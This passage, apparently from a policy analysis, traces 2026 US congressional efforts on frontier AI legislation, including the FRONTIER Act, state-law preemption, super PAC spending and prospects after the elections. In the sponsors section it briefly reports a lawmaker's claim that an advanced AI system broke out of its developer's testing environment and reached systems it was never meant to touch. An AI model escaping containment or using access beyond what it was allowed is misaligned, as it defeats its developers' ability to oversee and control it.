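The advertising aimed at Trahan came from people who wanted stricter rules. Days before the draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began a campaign in Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation." ARI's president, Brad Carson of the Public First network, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

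In May, Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter warning that preemption could threaten Massachusetts laws, including one against deepfake revenge porn. After the draft came out, progressives in the state also criticised Trahan. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) called the criticism a preview of the "political minefield" facing liberal Democrats who compromise on AI.

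Trahan got little support from her own party. On the day the draft was released, a commission of House Democrats working on AI policy said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. One of the commission's leaders, Ted Lieu of California, later said it spoke only for itself, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He shared her sense of urgency but said a bill needed broader agreement among members and outside groups.

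Leading the Future also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, so Trahan had little to fear from the group over her draft. For a Democrat in her position, the political risk of compromise came mainly from her own side. That risk could have discouraged other Democrats from joining her, and anyone who counted only the bill's supporters might have mistaken their caution for fear of the industry.

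### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The table compares it with the June draft, using Roll Call's and DLA Piper's accounts of the draft, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, and ARI's response.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must publish a safety framework | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
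| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protections included | No channel for reporting violations |
| Maximum fine for breaking the safety rules | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |

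The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place its heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

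Under that test, a company that expects enormous benefits from a model could accept a substantial risk and still argue that it complied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would make the initial decision.

The bill would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Each violation of an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Three House Republicans sponsored the bill even though Governor Hochul had removed a release ban from New York's RAISE Act seven months earlier.

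Companies would also gain something from that power. If a developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had criticised the government's response to one AI company as heavy-handed, based on improvised legal authority and lacking due process. A developer worried about another such intervention might prefer a written procedure, even one that allowed a shutdown.

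The bill has a gap similar to one in the final RAISE Act. A laboratory that has spent billions on development but has little revenue would not count as a large developer. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an annual audit.

Preemption remained the main dispute. ARI complained that state safeguards would lose their force immediately, while the federal system of outside verification would take years to build. The deadlines in the bill support that concern. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. Even if the department issued that licence on the day its rules were due, developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier.

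ARI also said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, so an employee could report a stolen model. An employee who knew only that the company was ignoring its own safety framework would have no such way to report it.

Still, the July text won over some critics of the draft. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. The consumer group Public Knowledge also praised it, according to Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. ARI's advertising probably contributed to the changes, but unions, civil liberties groups and House Democrats had also demanded changes.

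### What the sponsors' conduct shows

The bill was introduced thirty days after Bores's defeat. All six sponsors stayed, and the new text contained safeguards that satisfied some of the draft's critics. If the defeat had frightened the sponsors, some of them would probably have withdrawn or insisted on weaker duties.

This is fairly good evidence that the attack on Bores did not deter these members. It is weaker evidence about Congress as a whole, because the bill offered Leading the Future much of what it wanted. The bill would have replaced state safety laws with a national standard, and the network had already accepted reporting duties in New York. The emergency orders went further than anything the network had publicly supported, but a sponsor could reasonably expect it to tolerate them in return for preemption.

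LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only the original six sponsors in September. Fear of the industry could explain why nobody had joined them, but so could the House's usual August recess and many Democrats' opposition to any preemption of state safety laws.

The sponsors gave other reasons for acting. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had that week broken "out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch, according to Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress". The sponsors had been negotiating the bill for months, so the incident can't fully explain it, but it gave a Republican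 a concrete reason to demand disclosure without sounding hostile to innovation.

### Stricter proposals in the autumn

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a public fund that would take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. The government would get enough votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. Roll Call reported that Trump was also interested in public stakes, although he described them as a way for Americans to share in the profits.

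In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would therefore prohibit much of what the FRONTIER Act would audit. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

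Sanders and Casar opposed the industry's interests more directly than any sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so super PACs did not keep such ideas out of Congress. But Sanders won a six-year term in 2024, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Members like these have built their careers on opposing large companies, and their conduct is a poor guide to what a cautious member with no firm view on AI would do.

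Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had also published a framework for frontier AI by early October. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, gave it a mixed review. He argued that a federal law had to preempt state laws to be useful, because a costly and confusing patchwork of state laws would defeat its purpose.

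After the elections, Trahan announced she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she proposed giving independent evaluators a permanent presence inside the largest laboratories and requiring developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrective actions or pause the model. This would let the government step in earlier than under the July bill, which required a finding that the catastrophe was imminent.

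Trahan attributed the weaker version to party control. She wrote that the FRONTIER Act's requirements had once felt like "the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress" and were now "table stakes". Her explanation fits the timing well, because the Democratic victory changed what could pass. But the industry's candidates also did badly that month, so a member who had feared its money would have become bolder at the same time.

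Trahan had also become more supportive of state laws. In July she promised developers "a single, clear national standard", but in December she wrote that state safeguards had given Congress a blueprint. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, would reconcile those positions. It would also address Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling, but developers would still have to comply with different state rules.

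### What members say about the money

The six sponsors each issued a statement when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. They talked about catastrophic risk, innovation and the danger of Congress acting too late, and none mentioned super PACs or campaign donations. As with the state legislators, their silence is weak evidence either way about whether industry spending influenced them.

Trahan had been blunter about lobbying a year earlier, when she said that "the moment that Big Tech started lobbying" against a bipartisan privacy bill, the Republican speaker and majority leader "caved" and killed it (Trahan, 2025). She was attacking the other party's leaders, and the episode did not involve AI super PACs. But if she was right, companies can stop a bill by persuading the few people who control the House schedule, without frightening other members.

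Candidates who expected to gain from the industry's unpopularity, such as Micah Lasher and Annie Andrews, spoke more freely about its money. Their remarks are good evidence that some politicians saw the money as a campaign issue. But Lasher had just benefited from the attack on Bores, and Andrews was campaigning on data centres, so neither was defying a threat over AI safety rules.

Advocacy groups had also urged several Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. A candidate who agreed could turn down direct donations and ask the network to stay away, but could not legally stop it from advertising, so a pledge offers no protection from attack. A candidate the industry was never going to help also gives up little by making one. Refusing help in a close race would be a much better sign of independence.

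### Why donations and votes are hard to compare

An obvious way to test the money's influence is to compare how members voted with whether they received it, as Ferguson and colleagues did for crypto money and the GENIUS Act. There is far less voting data on AI safety rules, because the House had held no floor vote on an AI safety bill by mid-September. Sponsorship is a poor substitute for votes, since a member may decline to sponsor a bill for many reasons and still vote for it.

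Even with a vote to study, comparing the members super PACs supported with the rest could mislead, because super PACs mostly support people who already agree with them. Suppose 60 of 100 members dislike AI safety rules and 40 favour them. A super PAC supports 27 of the sceptics and 3 of the others, without changing anyone's mind. Then 3 of the 30 members it supported, or 10 percent, would vote for a safety bill, compared with 37 of the other 70, or 53 percent. The 43-point gap would come entirely from the super PAC's choice of whom to support.

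Threats also distort the comparison, because members who give in avoid an attack and are counted among those the super PAC left alone, while members who hold firm may be attacked. Researchers could then find that attacked members supported safety rules more than other members did, even if the threat of attack had changed many votes. They could not have made this comparison for Leading the Future in 2026, because its only target in a congressional race was Bores, who was not in Congress.

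The network also spent money to support Nathaniel Moran, even though he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A study would therefore be wrong to treat all of the network's spending as a reward for opposing regulation.

A better study would follow the same members over time. Suppose support for a safety bill fell from 40 to 30 percent among members facing difficult primaries after the network launched, but only from 40 to 38 percent among members about to retire. Both groups would have seen the same news and heard much the same lobbying, so the extra eight-point drop would suggest that electoral pressure mattered. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the industry's money from that of primary voters' views. They would also need members' positions on comparable bills before August 2025. The 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium can't show how members differed, because almost everyone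 voted the same way.

### Why no safety bill reached the House floor

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members were by then more willing to regulate AI, though he expected progress to be slow. On 16 September, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act at once (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

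House leaders are the simplest explanation for the delay. In June Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Scalise supported preemption but did not say how long it should last or which state laws it should cover. As majority leader, he could keep the bill off the floor whether or not ordinary members were afraid to vote for it.

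The House did pass a bill on a related subject on 16 September, the Associated Press reported. It would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Members could explain that vote to anyone worried about an electricity bill, but a vote on verification organisations and model weights would have been harder to explain and would have divided Democrats over preemption.

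The sponsors also had little legislative time left, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) pointed out, although Trahan said on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year". Six weeks later the sponsors introduced a new bill, which the House referred to two committees. The president's dislike of mandatory rules gave Republican leaders another reason not to hurry. These obstacles could have stopped the FRONTIER Act even without AI super PACs, but the money may also have made some members less willing to push their leaders.

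### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to introduce her revised FRONTIER Act in the new one, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their ban. Lieu's commission had promised House Democratic leaders its own framework by the end of 2026.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. Trahan also plans a bill on companies' liability for harm from AI systems, her deputy chief of staff said in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, listed protection from data centres' energy costs as one of his priorities.

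Investors took the prospect of legislation seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections, although Claims Journal reported that doubts about the return on AI investment contributed to the fall. Investors would have had less reason to sell if they had expected the industry's super PACs to keep Congress from legislating.

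Trump remains the larger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as Scalise tried to do with preemption in 2025. Committee control also lets them call company executives to testify, and Casar has already said the executives should do so under oath.
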